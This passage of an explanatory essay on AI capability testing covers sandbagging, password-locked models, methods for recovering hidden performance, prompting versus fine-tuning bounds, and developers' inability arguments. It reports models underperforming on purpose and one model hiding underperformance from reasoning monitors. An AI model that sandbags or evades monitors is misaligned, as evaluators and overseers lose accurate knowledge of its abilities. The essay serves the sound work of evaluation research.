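Natural sandbagging might also be easier to notice. Cedar and Oak were trained directly to underperform, so they never had to decide when to do it. A model without such training might have to work out whether it was being tested and how badly to perform, and its written reasoning could reveal this. In an informal commentary on the game, Taylor, Black and colleagues add that their models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, which may be why questioning them revealed nothing.

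The commentary also concedes that a password-locked model has the same structure as an honest model that needs a better prompt, since both do better under some circumstance that the tester hasn't found. This is a serious flaw in the experiment for detecting bad intentions, but closer to an advantage for measuring sensitivity. To argue that a model is unable to do something, one has to rule out accidental as well as deliberate underperformance.

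Experiments with models' internal activity suggest that the distinction between kinds of hiding is real. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's activity when it answered honestly with its activity when it hid what it could do. They found the direction in which the two differed and set the activity along that direction to its value during honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the hidden performance without changing any weights.

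But the direction differed depending on whether the researchers had induced the sandbagging by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and a direction found for a prompted model didn't work on a fine-tuned one. The method recovered only 44% of the hidden performance in one locked model that other researchers had built, and it failed on models treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activity differently each time the model runs. A tester who had measured a sensitivity near 100% on password locks would have greatly overestimated it for circuit breaking by assuming the same figure. Le and colleagues also needed examples of the model answering honestly, which someone testing an unfamiliar model may not have.

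Researchers are trying to make planted sandbagging more realistic, though password locks remain common in recent work, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). *Propensities Please* (2026) gives the test model a motive instead of a password. The researchers give the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and warn it that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that prevent this. They then present harmless questions as part of an invented test of that kind. This is closer to the natural case, but they still explicitly tell the model to underperform.

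It is also possible that a more capable model would resist training meant to reveal its abilities.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Che and colleagues argue that testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on what it can do. If a prompt that doesn't supply the answers gets the model to score 38%, the model can score at least 38%. Prompting can't rule out the existence of a better prompt, because there are far more possible twenty-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Che and colleagues therefore propose altering the model as well, to get a more cautious estimate of its worst behaviour.

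The table shows scores on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%.

| Version of Llama 3 8B | Ordinary score | Best score from five prompt methods | Best score from six ways of altering the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU, which disrupts activity on the unwanted subject | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |

After being altered, the circuit-broken model came within a few points of its original score. Someone who had tested it with prompts alone would have concluded that it knew almost nothing.

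The better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt method from the UK AI Security Institute that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on only 60. An attacker using that method would have got more out of the other five versions than the fine-tuning results predicted.

So the result of fine-tuning is an estimate, not a true upper bound. A true upper bound must hold for every possible prompt, but fine-tuning is another search and may miss something. Even for the untreated model in the table, the best prompt beat every alteration. Fine-tuning can also give too high an estimate, because it may create abilities that no prompt could have elicited. All the figures come from one fairly small model and one subject, so the rate of 60 in 65 may not apply to other models or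 subjects.

The estimate also depends on who the attacker is. If the public can reach a model only through prompts, testing it with fine-tuning gives the developer a margin of safety. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can fine-tune the model too, perhaps better than the developer did. The developer's fine-tuning result is then a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, just as the best known prompt's result is a lower bound on what prompting can achieve.

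Developers sometimes use "upper bound" more loosely. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it tests abilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is a sensible way to find the highest score among the available settings, but a better prompt, better tools or fine-tuning could still raise it.

### How developers argue inability

OpenAI's inability argument for gpt-oss is the most thorough one published for an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but not enough to build such a model from scratch.

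The results show why testing the released version isn't enough. The released version scored zero on one set of long-answer questions about biological threats because it refused every time, but after fine-tuning, the model scored higher than the experts. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training aimed at that weakness. It improved on professional hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and it solved nothing in simulated computer networks without hints.

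Overall, the fine-tuned model scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. This comparison contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The argument therefore depends on the earlier judgment of o3. If the tests missed something, they could have underestimated both models for the same reason.

Wallace and colleagues also checked whether more effort would change the results. In biology, they had the model answer each question many times and took the most common answer, but this didn't improve the score. That is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it may seem, because a majority vote can't reveal a right answer that the model gives only occasionally. In hacking, they counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, and the score kept rising with more attempts. They estimated that it would reach 75% with 367 attempts per puzzle, which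 a well-funded attacker could afford in some settings.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" gives several reasons why it may have underestimated the worst case. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and an attacker might train the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison with them is uneven, though this would mostly make gpt-oss look more dangerous than its rivals.

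By 2026, arguments from inability covered fewer dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats the models as High risk in biology and hacking and relies on safeguards for both. It still argues from inability that the models are below the top level, "Critical", because in testing they could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. It reports scores as a curve over different amounts of reasoning, which gives readers some idea of whether more reasoning would help.

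Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company's next major model had reached the Critical level in hacking. The July judgment concerned a different model, so this doesn't show it was wrong, but an inability argument can't be carried over from one model to its successor. The same document reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform on tests, it could do so undetected by monitors that read its reasoning. Monitoring was one of the three ways of ruling out sandbagging, so developers now have more reason to rely on training.

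Anthropic's judgments became less certain too. In June 2026, it decided that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". For a later version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a variant that doesn't refuse requests could run online influence campaigns. The variant scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic added that the test appeared saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. A saturated test can no longer support the argument that a model lacks a capability, so the developer has to find a harder test or rely on safeguards.

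### What makes absence more credible

Some evidence lowers the probability that a model has an ability before anyone tests for it. The best such evidence is knowledge of the training data. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that nobody needs to test for the ability to process audio, because its design and training data show that it can't. Filtering the training data gives similar but weaker evidence. This kind of argument also weakens as models become more autonomous, since a model that lacks a tool might find a way to get it.

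Limited capacity also makes absence more likely. Stable Diffusion, for example, is too small to store most of its training images. But capacity limits only the total amount a network stores, so it can't rule out one short, dangerous piece of information.

A low starting probability can make up for a weak test. If the training data and the model's size suggest a 2% probability that the model has an ability, a failed test with a sensitivity of only 30% lowers that probability to 1.4%. If the starting probability is 20%, failure on a much better test leaves a higher probability, 2.4%.

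Other evidence supports the claim that the test would have found the ability. If scores stop rising as testers add attempts, reasoning, tools and training, there is probably less left to find. That inference covers only the kinds of effort they have tried, and a sandbagging model's scores could also level off. Comparing the model with smaller ones from the same family is a partial check. If scores rise steadily with size and then stall or drop in the largest model, testers should suspect the test or the model before concluding that the ability is absent.

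Success at eliciting comparable planted abilities is the most direct evidence, because it measures the procedure's sensitivity. The planted ability should be about as hard as the dangerous one, in a similar model, and hidden in more than one way. To be 95% confident that a procedure finds at least 90% of such abilities, testers would need 29 successes in 29 trials, in models different enough for the results to be independent.
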